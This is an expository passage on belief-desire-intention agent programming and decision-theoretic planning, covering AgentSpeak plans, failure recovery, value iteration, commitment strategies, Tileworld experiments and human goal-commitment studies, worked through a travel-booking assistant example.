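Anand Rao published AgentSpeak in 1996 as a programming language that reduces PRS to its essentials. One widely used implementation is Jason, which Bordini and Hübner (2007), in *Jason*, present as an interpreter for an extended version of the language. Two AgentSpeak plans for the trip might look like this:

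```
+!reach(City) : railway(City)
    <- !buy_ticket(train, City);
       send_ticket(train).

+!reach(City) : airport(City)
    <- !buy_ticket(flight, City);
       send_ticket(flight).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger. The symbols "+!" mean that a new goal has arrived, so both plans respond to the goal of reaching some city. The part between the colon and the arrow is the context condition, which the agent's beliefs must support before it can use the plan. The rest is the body, a sequence of steps. A step that begins with "!" is a subgoal, so the agent must find another plan for it, while `send_ticket` is an action the agent can perform directly.

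Suppose the goal `reach(manchester)` arrives. The interpreter first collects the *relevant* plans, those whose trigger matches the event, and substitutes "manchester" for "City" in them. Both plans above are relevant, but a plan for filing expenses is not. The interpreter then checks the context conditions to find the *applicable* plans. If the agent believes that Manchester has a railway and an airport, both plans are applicable. If it believes there is a railway but has no belief about an airport, only the train plan is applicable.

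When several plans are applicable, the interpreter must select one. According to de Silva and colleagues, many BDI languages choose arbitrarily or follow the order of the plans in the program, and changing this means rewriting part of the interpreter. Jason makes the change easier by letting programmers supply their own selection functions. Without a custom function, an assistant whose program lists the train first will try the train first, regardless of that day's fares.

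The selected plan becomes an intention. Suppose the library also contains a plan for buying tickets, which has two actions, choosing a seat and paying. The stack then changes as follows.

| Pass | What the agent does | Steps still waiting, next one first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Selects the train plan and posts its subgoal, buying a ticket | Send ticket |
| 2 | Selects the ticket-buying plan and chooses a seat | Pay; send ticket |
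| 3 | Pays | Send ticket |
| 4 | Sends the ticket | None |

The agent chooses a plan for buying the ticket only when it reaches that step, so it can use what it has learned by then. The drawback is that it commits to the train before checking whether or how it can buy a ticket.

An agent with several intentions also has to decide which to advance. Many interpreters take one step from each in turn, which can make the intentions conflict. If the assistant is also replacing its principal's bank card, it might cancel the old card just before using it to pay for the train. De Silva and colleagues describe a scheduler by Yao and colleagues that can prevent such conflicts by simulating different orderings of the steps before choosing one.

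### Reacting to events

A change in belief can also trigger a plan. In an example from Bordini and Hübner's manual, an agent learns that an artist it likes is giving a concert and adopts the goal of booking tickets. The travel assistant could have a similar plan to look for another train when it receives a cancellation notice.

In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) criticise this use of plans. A plan triggered by a belief has no explicit goal, so while it runs, the program has no record of what the reaction is for. The programmer knows that the assistant looks for another train to get someone to a meeting, but the assistant may keep looking after the meeting is called off. This loses some of the benefit that Georgeff saw in storing goals.

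To fix this, they attach every plan to a goal and let the plan contain its own rules for reacting to events. The rule about cancellations would then belong to the train plan and apply only while that plan was running. They implemented this approach in Jason and ASTRA, another AgentSpeak platform, and report that it makes programs tidier and can run efficiently.

### Recovery after failure

Suppose the train sells out before the assistant can pay. According to *Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and de Silva, 2013), an agent running on a traditional BDI interpreter by default treats the goal as unachievable, even if its library contains an untried plan.

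Later languages handle failed goals better. Jason suspends the intention and posts an event reporting the failed goal, and the programmer can write a plan for that event. This plan might release any reserved seat and then post the goal again. The programmer also has to make sure that the agent records the failure in its beliefs. Otherwise, the train plan will still be the first applicable one, and the assistant will try the sold-out train again.

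CAN (an extension of AgentSpeak) and the commercial platform JACK recover from failed plans automatically. If a plan fails, the agent tries another applicable plan for the same goal. If none is left, it goes back to the goal one level up and looks for an alternative there. When the payment fails and the assistant has no other way to buy a train ticket, it returns to the goal of reaching Manchester and tries its plan for flying.

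The languages differ in when they check whether an alternative is applicable. JACK can check context conditions at the start and reuse the results later. CAN checks them when it needs the alternative, so an agent that has learned an airport is closed will not choose a flight from it.

This resembles the way a search program backs out of a dead end, except that the agent has already acted in the world and may not be able to undo the effects. If the assistant has already paid for a non-refundable taxi to the station, it can't recover the money by switching to the flight.

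A plan can also run to the end without achieving its goal. Xu (2020), in *Extending BDI Agents with Robust Program Execution, Adaptive Plan Library*, gives the example of an agent that performs its door-opening action on a jammed door. An interpreter that treats a completed plan as an achieved goal will not detect the failure. In CAN, a programmer can attach a success condition and a failure condition to a goal. If the plan ends and the success condition is still false, the agent runs the plan again. The agent stops if either condition becomes true.

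Bordini and colleagues include a similar test in every pass of their interpreter. The test starts at the bottom of the stack because once the agent has achieved a goal there, it no longer needs the plans above it. If a colleague gives the principal a lift to Manchester, the assistant can drop the seat selection, the payment and the ticket delivery all at once. The extra checking takes computing time but prevents unnecessary actions.

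### When no stored plan applies

If the meeting is on an island without a railway or an airport, both plans for reaching a place are relevant but neither is applicable, so the goal fails. The failure passes up to the goal that created this one, and if the assistant finds no alternative at any level, it gives up the whole intention. The assistant may be able to book a train to the port and a ferry to the island, but it will do neither unless somebody has written a plan that combines them.

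Xu argues that programmers cannot write a library that covers every situation, particularly in an uncertain environment. The library in effect stores solutions the programmer worked out beforehand, so the agent has no method of its own for problems the programmer did not foresee.

Adding a planner changes this. A planner is a program that builds a sequence of actions from descriptions of the individual actions. In STRIPS, a classic notation for such descriptions, each action has a precondition, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. For example, the precondition of taking the ferry is that the traveller is at the port, and afterwards the traveller is on the island and no longer at the port.

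The simplest method is forward search. Starting from the current state, the planner picks an action whose precondition holds, works out the resulting state and continues from there. If it reaches a dead end or a state it has already visited, it goes back and tries a different action. When it reaches a state that satisfies the goal, the actions that led there form the plan. In this case, the plan is to take the train to the port and then the ferry to the island.

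The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length. With 10 applicable actions at every step, there are a million six-step sequences. Meneguzzi and de Silva say that BDI languages rely on ready-made plans because this kind of search takes so much computation. A practical compromise is to use a plan from the library when there is a suitable one and the planner when there isn't.

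Propice-plan, a system that Despouys and Ingrand built on PRS in 1999, works this way. Its programmers state the expected effects of each stored plan. One module uses these effects to simulate the applicable plans and picks one predicted to run without failure. If it finds none, a planner assembles a new plan from the stored ones. The agent checks the new plan's conditions before starting it, since the world may have changed during planning.

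Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues defined how to translate an agent's mental states into a planning problem, and the resulting plan back into mental states. They tested this by adding the Graphplan planning algorithm to X-BDI, a logic-based BDI interpreter, and applied the prototype to a production cell case study. Researchers have also looked for ways to generate library plans from formal logic, as in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025).

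An agent that can make new plans may benefit from keeping them. Xu proposes methods for adding plans to the agent's library and removing those that no longer work, such as a plan for opening a door by its handle after a button has replaced the handle. Removing plans requires more care than adding them, because a plan that often fails may still be the agent's only plan for achieving a particular goal.

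Looking ahead also helps when the library contains enough plans. Meneguzzi and de Silva describe a holiday-booking agent that picks the cheapest flight, which lands at a remote airport. The taxi from there costs so much that the agent can't afford a hotel. An ordinary BDI agent discovers this after paying for the flight, while one that simulates its plans first can choose a more expensive flight to a closer airport. Meneguzzi and de Silva suggest that lookahead is worthwhile when actions use up important resources, cannot be undone, have unwanted side effects or take longer to perform than to simulate. Booking travel usually meets at least the first two conditions.

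Classical planners assume that each action has one known result, so they treat a train that is often full the same as one that always has seats. An agent needs probabilities to account for the difference.

### Expected utility and the Bellman equation

For a single choice, the utility-based agent applies the expected-utility formula to every available action and takes the action with the highest result.

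With a punctual arrival worth £200, the three options for the trip come out as follows:

- Train: 0.95 × (200 − 60) + 0.05 × (0 − 60) = 130
- Bus: 0.70 × (200 − 20) + 0.30 × (0 − 20) = 120
- Flight: 0.99 × (200 − 120) + 0.01 × (0 − 120) = 78

The agent therefore books the train. This calculation assumes that the booking will succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability 0.8, that a failed attempt carries no penalty, and that bus and flight bookings always succeed. The value of trying the train then depends on what the agent will do if the attempt fails.

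The Bellman equation handles this kind of dependence in a Markov decision process:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state *s*, the highest expected total reward that the agent can collect from that state onwards. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action *a* in that state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is the discount factor. The equation defines the value of a state as the expected immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. In every state, the best policy takes an action that maximizes this sum.

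### Value iteration

The equation has V on both sides, so the agent needs the values of V to calculate them. *Value iteration* solves the equation by repeated correction. The program gives every state an initial value, usually zero. It then calculates a new value for each state from the right-hand side of the equation, using the previous round's values. It repeats this step until every value changes by less than some small amount.

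The booking problem needs only three states: the assistant has not tried anything, the train booking has failed, or the assistant has a ticket. The last state ends the problem and has a value of zero, because the reward for booking already includes the expected benefit of the journey. Discounting is unnecessary, so γ is 1.

| Sweep | Value after a failed train booking | Value before trying anything | Best first action |
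| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | Bus |
| 2 | 120 | 128 | Train |
| 3 | 120 | 128 | Train |

In the first sweep, trying the train scores only 0.8 × 130 = 104, because the program still counts the state after a failed booking as worthless. The bus looks better at 120. The same sweep also establishes that the assistant can get 120 after a failure by taking the bus. In the second sweep, the train therefore scores

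0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 120 = 128.

The third sweep changes nothing, so the program stops. The resulting policy is to try the train and, if that fails, book the bus.

Larger problems take more sweeps. When γ is below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ at 0.9, the program needs at most 22 sweeps to reduce that error to a tenth of its starting value.

The number of states is usually the bigger obstacle. In each sweep, the program considers every action in every state and every state that action might lead to. If any state can follow any other, doubling the number of states quadruples the work. Each feature the designer adds also multiplies the number of states. Suppose a fuller model of the trip records the time (96 five-minute steps), the location (10 possibilities), which of three tickets the principal holds (8 combinations) and which of three services are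 running (8 combinations). That makes 96 × 10 × 8 × 8 = 61,440 states. Ten more yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining or whether the principal has luggage, bring the total to about 63 million. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

Designers can reduce the work by considering only states that the agent might reach from its present one, or by estimating values from samples instead of calculating them all. These methods are often no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. POMDPs are even harder to solve because the agent has to choose an action for each probability distribution over the states it might be in, and there are infinitely many such distributions.

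Once the agent has a policy, choosing an action is as quick as looking up a plan, and often quicker. But the policy depends on the model used to calculate it. If fares change or a strike begins, and the state does not record these things, the agent has to update the model and run the calculation again. A BDI agent avoids this calculation and does not have to enumerate the possible states of the world. Its lookup time depends on the size of the plan library and how hard the context conditions are to check.

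### The same trip with a plan library

Consider a BDI assistant whose program lists the train plan first, then the flight, then the bus. It takes the first applicable plan and moves to the next after a failure. Like the utility-based assistant, it tries the train. If the booking fails, it buys a plane ticket, so its expected score is

0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 78 = 119.6.

This is 8.4 less than the utility-based assistant's 128. It is also slightly less than the 120 the assistant would get by booking the bus at the start, so the poor second choice cancels out the benefit of a good first one. If the programmer moves the bus above the flight, the BDI assistant also scores 128 and behaves exactly like the utility-based one. The shortfall comes from the order of the plans, and a BDI agent with a well-ordered library can match the best policy without calculating anything.

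The order "train, flight, bus" would suit a different principal, one who values punctuality at between about £345 and £1,500. Below that range the bus is better than the flight, and above it the flight is better than the train. A programmer who lists the plans in this order has in effect assumed a value in that range, perhaps without thinking of a number. The program does not record this assumption, so it is easy to miss when the assistant gets a new principal.

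A fixed order can also become wrong when circumstances change. Suppose the bus is filling up and will be full by the time the assistant learns that the train booking has failed. The flight is then the only fallback, and trying the train first is worth 119.6, slightly less than the 120 for booking the bus immediately. If the train booking has only a 50% chance of success, trying it first is worth 104. A utility-based assistant with these facts in its model books the bus immediately. The BDI assistant still tries the train first, unless the programmer foresaw the problem and wrote a context condition for it.

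The utility-based assistant can also choose badly if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose the bus arrives on time in 40% of cases, not 70%. The bus is then worth 0.40 × 200 − 20 = 60, but the assistant still values it at 120 and uses it as the fallback. The assistant's true expected score is 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 60 = 116, which is lower than the BDI assistant's 119.6. Value iteration finds the best policy for the model but does not check whether the model is accurate.

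The model can also omit a state. If the designer didn't allow for a failed booking, the policy has no action to take after one. Like a BDI agent with no applicable plan, the assistant then needs another procedure, such as removing the train from its options and recalculating.

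## When should an agent keep to its plan, and what does commitment cost?

An agent should keep to its plan unless the likely benefit of reconsidering outweighs the time and computation required. The agent cannot know the benefit until it has reconsidered, so designers give it rules for deciding when to do so, based on information that takes less computation to obtain. In simulated grid worlds, agents that commit firmly to their plans have tended to do better when planning is slow, while agents that reconsider often have done better when planning takes no time and the world changes quickly.

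### Rules for dropping an intention

Rao and Georgeff describe a dilemma in which an agent that reconsiders its plan at every step has less time to act, while one that never reconsiders may complete a plan that stopped making sense halfway through. A faster method of choosing leaves less time for the world to change during the calculation, though its choices may be slightly worse.

One compromise is for the agent to reconsider its plan only after significant changes. This assumes that the agent can recognise such changes immediately, which is easy for a cancelled train and harder for a gradual rise in fares.

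They distinguish three commitment strategies:

- A *blindly committed* agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intention. In effect, it continues until it believes it has succeeded.
- A *single-minded* agent accepts changes to its beliefs, so it drops an intention that it has come to believe is impossible.
- An *open-minded* agent also accepts changes to its desires, so it drops an intention when it no longer wants the result.

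Suppose the travel assistant intends to send its principal to the meeting by train.

| What happens | Blindly committed | Single-minded | Open-minded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator cancels the train | Keeps the intention | Drops it | Drops it |
| The principal no longer wants to go | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Drops it |
| A better service becomes available | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it |

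Even the open-minded agent keeps its plan to take the train when a better service appears, because the train is still possible and the principal still wants to make the trip. To switch, the agent needs another rule for when to compare its options again.

Rao and Georgeff left the choice of strategy to the designer and did not claim that one was right for every application. The designer can also adjust the strategy in the interpreter, by choosing which changes to the agent's intentions go into the event queue and so prompt the agent to look for new options.

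### The landing order at Sydney airport

OASIS, Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. In 1995 it was undergoing parallel evaluation trials at Sydney airport with live radar data. One of its agents, the sequencer, worked out the best landing order and an arrival time for each aircraft. It took account of aircraft performance, required separation, wind, runway assignments and a cost function.

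The sequencer then committed to this order single-mindedly. It would give up the order only when it believed that all the aircraft had landed as planned, or when it no longer believed that the next aircraft could meet its assigned time. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that classical decision theory would instead require recalculating the whole sequence after any change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still land on time.

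Suppose the wind shifts so that swapping the third and fourth aircraft would save a minute of delay. Because the sequencer is committed to its plan, it keeps the order and gives up that saving. In return, it avoids a calculation that the next shift in the wind might make obsolete, and the controllers don't have to give new instructions to pilots who are already following the old ones.

The rule is quite coarse because it checks only the next aircraft. If the fifth aircraft in the queue can no longer meet its time, the sequencer as described does nothing until that aircraft reaches the front, although an earlier change might have been easier. Rao and Georgeff do not report how the rule compared with constant recalculation in delay or fuel use, so OASIS shows that engineers found single-minded commitment workable, but not that it was the best choice.

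### What reconsidering is worth

Suppose the assistant has reserved a seat on the train but has not paid, and the fare rises from £60 to £75. The expected utility of the train is now 0.95 × 200 − 75 = 115. The expected utility of the bus is still 120, so the bus is now better by 5.

A single-minded assistant keeps the train, since it can still buy the ticket. An assistant that recalculates after every change switches to the bus and gains 5. But suppose looking up the services and comparing them again costs the equivalent of £8 in computing and delay. The assistant that switches ends up with 120 − 8 = 112, which is 3 less than if it had ignored the rise. An assistant that accounts for the cost of reconsidering keeps the train.

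The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. Type I maximises expected utility as if deliberation took no time or effort, while type II takes both into account. The economist Herbert Simon had already argued that people with limited time and knowledge "satisfice", accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

The assistant cannot save the £8 by applying this to the fare, because it has to make the comparison to learn that it would gain exactly 5. It needs a test that it can apply before comparing the train and the bus, and here the designer can work one out in advance. The train was ahead by 10, so a £15 rise in its fare puts the bus ahead by 5, and an £18 rise puts the bus ahead by 8, just enough to cover the cost of comparing. The assistant should therefore reconsider only if the train fare goes above £78. This is a simple version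 of the filter override that Bratman and colleagues proposed, and it is valid only while the bus fare and the other numbers stay the same.

Often the agent knows even less. Suppose an alert shows that the fare has risen but not by how much, and the assistant considers rises of £5, £15 and £45 equally likely. Reconsidering would gain it 0, 5 or 35, an average of about 13. The assistant should reconsider because this average is more than 8, although there is a two-in-three chance that the actual gain will be less than 8.

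Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, review three general methods for decisions of this kind. The one closest to the fare example comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 proposed treating a piece of deliberation as an action with a value of its own:

Value of deliberating = expected utility of the action chosen afterwards − expected utility of the default action − cost of the time taken

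An agent with a plan takes the plan's next step by default. It deliberates as long as some deliberation has a positive value, and otherwise acts. Estimating these values could take a long time, so Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by having the agent consider one computation at a time, as if it were the last before acting. This can undervalue a series of computations that improves the agent's decision only after several steps.

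Another method schedules procedures whose answers improve the longer they run, such as a route planner that quickly finds a usable route and then keeps shortening it. The third, *bounded optimality*, means choosing the program that performs best on a given machine in a given environment, rather than requiring the best action every time. A fixed commitment rule could be bounded optimal even if it sometimes gives poor results, because a program that avoided those results might be too slow.

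### When deliberation would change the intention

*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) uses a different standard, which ignores the size of the gain. It calls an agent optimal if it deliberates whenever doing so will change its intentions, and only then. By this standard, the assistant should reconsider after the £15 rise, because it would switch to the bus. But once reconsidering costs £8, the switch leaves the principal worse off, so the standard suits cases where the burden of deliberating is small compared with the consequences of a wrong intention.

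A simulated robot called Milou illustrates the problem. It collects potato crisps from two rooms in a food factory and takes them to a laboratory. Its navigation system scores the current plan's adequacy from 0 to 1, ten times a second. A drop in this score triggers deliberation in the part of the program that holds the robot's intentions.

On its way to room A, the robot Milou finds the main door closed, and adequacy falls to 0. The navigation system finds another route through a cluttered corridor, which scores only 0.2. Milou deliberates and decides to visit room B first. When it comes back, the door is still closed and the score drops again. It deliberates a second time, but no other room is left to visit, so it keeps its intention and takes the corridor.

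The first deliberation was worthwhile by the standard Parsons and colleagues propose, and the second was wasted. A quick check for other errands would have prevented it, but each check is also a small piece of reasoning that takes time. Parsons and colleagues mention the possibility of a "tower of meta-controllers", in which one procedure decides when to deliberate and another decides how the first should make that decision. In practice, a designer has to stop adding procedures at some point and use a fixed rule.

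Milou also reacts only to trouble with its current plan. If someone opened a door onto an unexpected shortcut, the adequacy score would not fall, so the robot would not reconsider. The simulation is a single run meant to demonstrate the mechanism, so it does not show how often the rule leads to the right decision.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Researchers have tested commitment strategies mostly in the Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Holes appear and disappear as it works. The experimenter sets the rate of change, or *dynamism*, as the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes. *Effectiveness* is the agent's score as a share of what it could have achieved.

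In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version of Tileworld in which an agent scored by reaching a hole, without having to push a tile into it. They compared *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before making another, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they kept moving while cautious agents stopped to check plans that were still good, but cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had gone or a nearer one had appeared.

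Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The agent had to maintain its fuel supply and could build stockpiles of tiles. It earned more points for filling a hole with tiles of a matching shape, and it could carry several tiles at once, but doing so burned more fuel. These additions gave the agent more to think about, so extra deliberation could be worthwhile.

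The agents used the filter and override that Bratman and colleagues had proposed. Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time an agent takes to move one unit of distance.

More committed agents generally scored higher. The gap between the most and least committed agents was statistically significant at every rate of change from 3 to 50, but not at the slowest rate, 1, or the fastest, 60. At the slowest rate, scores varied so much between trials that any difference was hard to detect. At the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything.

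Between these extremes, the benefit of commitment rose, peaked and then fell as the world changed faster. Pollack explains that it rose because the filter screened out more options that the agent would otherwise have had to consider, and because the agent had less time to consider them. The benefit then fell because committed agents missed opportunities, and an agent that can complete only a few tasks loses more by ignoring a good one. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed did not improve its score, and making it less committed did not reduce it further.

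Pollack never found a rate of change at which commitment lowered the overall score, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents outperformed bold ones in fast-changing worlds. Several differences between the designs could explain this. Pollack's most committed agent could still reconsider occasionally, which a bold agent cannot do. Reconsidering may also have taken more of the agent's time in Pollack's richer world, which would favour commitment.

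### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge directly tested the effect of planning time. They applied Russell and Wefald's method to a BDI agent so that it decided while running whether to continue or think again. They compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a 20 × 20 grid, with dynamism from 1 to 80 and planning times of 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. Each setting had 25 trials of 15,000 time steps.

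Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 steps of the world. At a dynamism of 1, the agent had at least 240 moves to reach a hole, and crossing the grid took at most 19. At a dynamism of 80, it had between 3 and 12 moves, so many holes disappeared before it could reach them.

The adaptive agent used a simple rule. It continued towards its chosen hole if

distance to that hole < average distance to a cell ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated,

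and otherwise it deliberated. If the average distance is 10 and two new holes have probably appeared, the threshold is 5. The agent carries on if its hole is 4 moves away and thinks again if it is 7 moves away.

When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. The adaptive agent beat both at every level of dynamism. When planning took longer, the adaptive agent's effectiveness came very close to the bold agent's, though it made fewer moves. The cautious agent lost the most effectiveness when planning was slow, because it made a new plan after each move.

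A bold agent could win even when planning took no time, which may seem odd. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it is natural to stick with a plan in a world that is unlikely to change. Perhaps an agent that keeps choosing the nearest hole keeps changing direction and wastes the moves it has already made.

They also found that the adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer. They explain that the world changes more during a longer planning period, which makes it attractive to replan sooner. The fare example suggests the opposite, because there a higher cost of reconsidering is a reason to reconsider less. Their general theory includes planning cost, but the rule they used in the Tileworld does not, so the result may describe this rule better than it describes how an ideal agent should behave.

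The experimenters also gave the adaptive agent the statistics that govern how often holes appear, and kept them fixed. Few real agents have this advantage. An assistant that had to learn how often fares change, in a market where that pattern also changes, would make worse estimates.

### Markov decision processes on larger grids

These experiments compare BDI agents with one another, so they cannot show how far any agent falls short of the optimal policy. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), Simari and Parsons tried to measure this gap by treating the simplified Tileworld as an MDP.

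On an n × n grid, the agent can be in any of n² cells, and each cell may or may not contain a hole, so the full model has n² × 2^(n²) states.

| Grid | Number of states |
| --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 6 × 6 | About 2.5 trillion |
| 7 × 7 | About 10¹⁶ |
| 10 × 10 | About 10³² |

Simari and Parsons put the practical limit for exact calculation at a 4 × 4 grid, or 5 × 5 on a computer with reasonable resources. For larger grids they used approximations. In one, the agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. In another, called the moving window, the agent combined solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids and saw only three cells in every direction. They compared these agents with Schut's BDI agent, running each model 20 times at each rate of change.

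On a 7 × 7 grid, the MDP agent that tracked the three nearest holes did best, beating the BDI agent even when the latter could replan without losing any time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did better, even with a planning cost of 2. It was far ahead when the world changed slowly and was never behind. The gap closed at the highest rates of change, where holes disappeared before any agent could reach them.

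On the larger grid, the BDI agent considered the whole board and headed for one hole, while the MDP agents planned more carefully but could use only a small part of the information. The result is better evidence of how simplifying an MDP weakens it than of the value of commitment. Simari and Parsons called their work preliminary and their approximations somewhat crude, and said that better methods might change the result for large grids.

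### Faster computers and richer problems

Faster hardware alone extends exact calculation to grids only a row or two larger. Storing one eight-byte number for every state of the 6 × 6 grid takes about 20 terabytes, which is now manageable, but the 7 × 7 grid takes about 220 petabytes. The 20 × 20 grid has about 10¹²³ states, far too many for any computer to list.

Better methods have made more difference, because they do not need to list the states. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaGo, a program that learned to estimate the value of a Go position and searched only some of the moves that might follow. Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions on a 19 × 19 board. It differs from the Tileworld in many ways, but AlphaGo shows that a huge number of states no longer rules out strong play. The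 20 × 20 result therefore reflects the approximations of 2004, and a modern comparison could favor either design.

Faster computers also help BDI agents. The experimenters chose the planning time in the Tileworld, and its effect depends on how quickly the world changes. A modern computer can find a path across a 20 × 20 grid in a tiny fraction of a second, so many practical problems now resemble the experiments in which planning took no time. In those experiments, the adaptive agent still did best, but constant reconsideration was no longer a serious handicap and worked better than bold commitment in fast-changing worlds.

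The travel assistant can compare three expected utilities almost instantly. If reconsidering costs £8, nearly all of that must come from finding up-to-date information and delaying the booking. For small problems, saving computing time is therefore a much weaker reason to commit to a plan than it once was, though it still applies when each round of deliberation involves a long search.

The simplified Tileworld also leaves out much of what makes commitment valuable. Its agent plans for one hole at a time, so no later plan depends on an earlier one, and nobody else relies on where it is going. If it drops a plan, it loses only the planning time and the moves already made. Bratman's traveller, by contrast, has made other arrangements that depend on the flight home.

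Suppose the assistant has already paid for a non-refundable taxi to the railway station, and going to the bus station would require another taxi at £10. Switching to the bus is then worth 110, and the train at the higher fare is still worth 115. An agent that recalculates from scratch will keep the train if its model includes the extra taxi. Much of what looks like commitment can come from accurately counting the losses from switching. A commitment strategy is most useful when the designer cannot list these losses or the agent cannot evaluate them in time.

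Pollack accepted the Tileworld's artificiality in order to vary one feature at a time. The experiments are good evidence that the best level of commitment depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes. They do not show which level is best for an airport or a travel service, where changing course has different costs and nobody knows the maximum possible score.

### How firmly people commit

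People seem to commit more firmly than a utility-maximising model would. In *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), 50 students steered a figure across a 15 × 15 grid to either of two equally attractive restaurants. The instructions asked for as few steps as possible and did not mention intention or commitment. At each step, random drift had a 10% chance of pushing the figure off course.

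In the last of ten rounds, the experimenters secretly controlled the drift. As soon as a participant first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the figure back the other way, leaving the chosen restaurant about two steps further away than the alternative. Of the 50 participants, 35 (70%) still continued to their original choice. An MDP agent playing the same game did so in none of its 50 runs.

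Participants also tended to keep their original destination when switching offered no advantage. In the earlier rounds, random drift sometimes left the figure equally far from both restaurants. Participants then kept their original destination in 30 of 41 cases, while the MDP agent did so in 26 of 52, as expected by chance. Participants who took longer to reveal a choice were more likely to stick to it.

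Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that intention is a mental state distinct from any combination of beliefs and desires. The first result also fits a simpler explanation. Changing course would have saved only about two key presses, so keeping the original goal was reasonable if noticing this and reconsidering took more effort than that. Calculation took no effort for the MDP agent, so the experiment does not distinguish a special attachment to intentions from the ordinary effort of reconsidering.

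*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* reports the same tendency in a different task. Participants collected items over many rounds, received a reward only for a full net, and stayed with their goals more than an optimal model would. *Building momentum* models people who persist too long, and its simulations suggest that they lose little compared with an optimal strategy if a goal's prospects change gradually.

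Besides saving effort, Bratman's other reason for having intentions is coordination. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the restaurant game to see whether playing beside someone else made a difference. Of 50 participants who played alone, 56% kept to the restaurant that had become the worse choice. This rose to 88% among those who played beside a computer-controlled figure they believed was another person, and to 92% among those beside a real person. The instructions said that the players' tasks were independent and that both could go to the same restaurant.

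Greater commitment made the participants less efficient. In the final round they took an average of 1.24 unnecessary steps when alone, 1.88 beside the computer-controlled figure and 2.48 beside another person. Distraction could explain part of the increase, since someone watching a second figure has less attention left for reconsidering. But commitment also rose when the other person merely sat in the room reading a book, which fits better with the idea that people keep to their plans partly to be predictable to others.

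## Can one design be translated into the other, or combined with it?

Researchers have translated each design into the other, but a BDI agent matches the best policy only if it already picks the best goal and the best way to reach it. Combining the designs has proved more useful. In a typical hybrid, programmers supply the goals and plans, and the agent uses probabilities and utilities to make the choices the plans leave open.

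### From a decision tree to beliefs, desires and intentions

Rao and Georgeff worked out a translation that keeps all the probabilities and payoffs before they reduced these to yes or no. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991) starts from a decision tree with decision nodes, where the agent chooses an action; chance nodes, where something outside the agent's control happens; and terminal nodes, which carry payoffs. Their algorithm converts the tree into a set of possible worlds. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they explain that the worlds represent what the agent does not know, and the branches inside each world represent what it can choose.

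The algorithm removes the chance nodes one at a time. For each possible outcome of a chance node, it makes a copy of the tree in which that outcome occurs and multiplies the copy's probability by the probability of the outcome. In the choice between the train and the bus, if their delays are independent, the algorithm first makes one copy in which the train is on time and one in which it is late. It then splits both copies according to whether the bus is on time, which gives four worlds.

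| World | Probability | Payoff of train | Payoff of bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both on time | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 | 140 | 180 |
| Only the train on time | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 | 140 | −20 |
| Only the bus on time | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 | −60 | 180 |
| Both late | 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 | −60 | −20 |

The probabilities become part of the agent's beliefs, and the payoffs become part of its desires, which the 1991 paper calls goals. The agent then applies a decision rule and keeps only the chosen path in each world. These trimmed worlds represent its intentions. If the rule is to maximise expected utility, the train scores 130 and the bus 120, as before, so the agent intends to take the train in all four worlds.

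The bus is better in three of those worlds, which have a combined probability of 0.715. The train is still the better choice overall because it is better by £160 in the remaining world, while the bus is better by only £40 in the most likely one. An agent that knew only which option was more likely to turn out better would take the bus.

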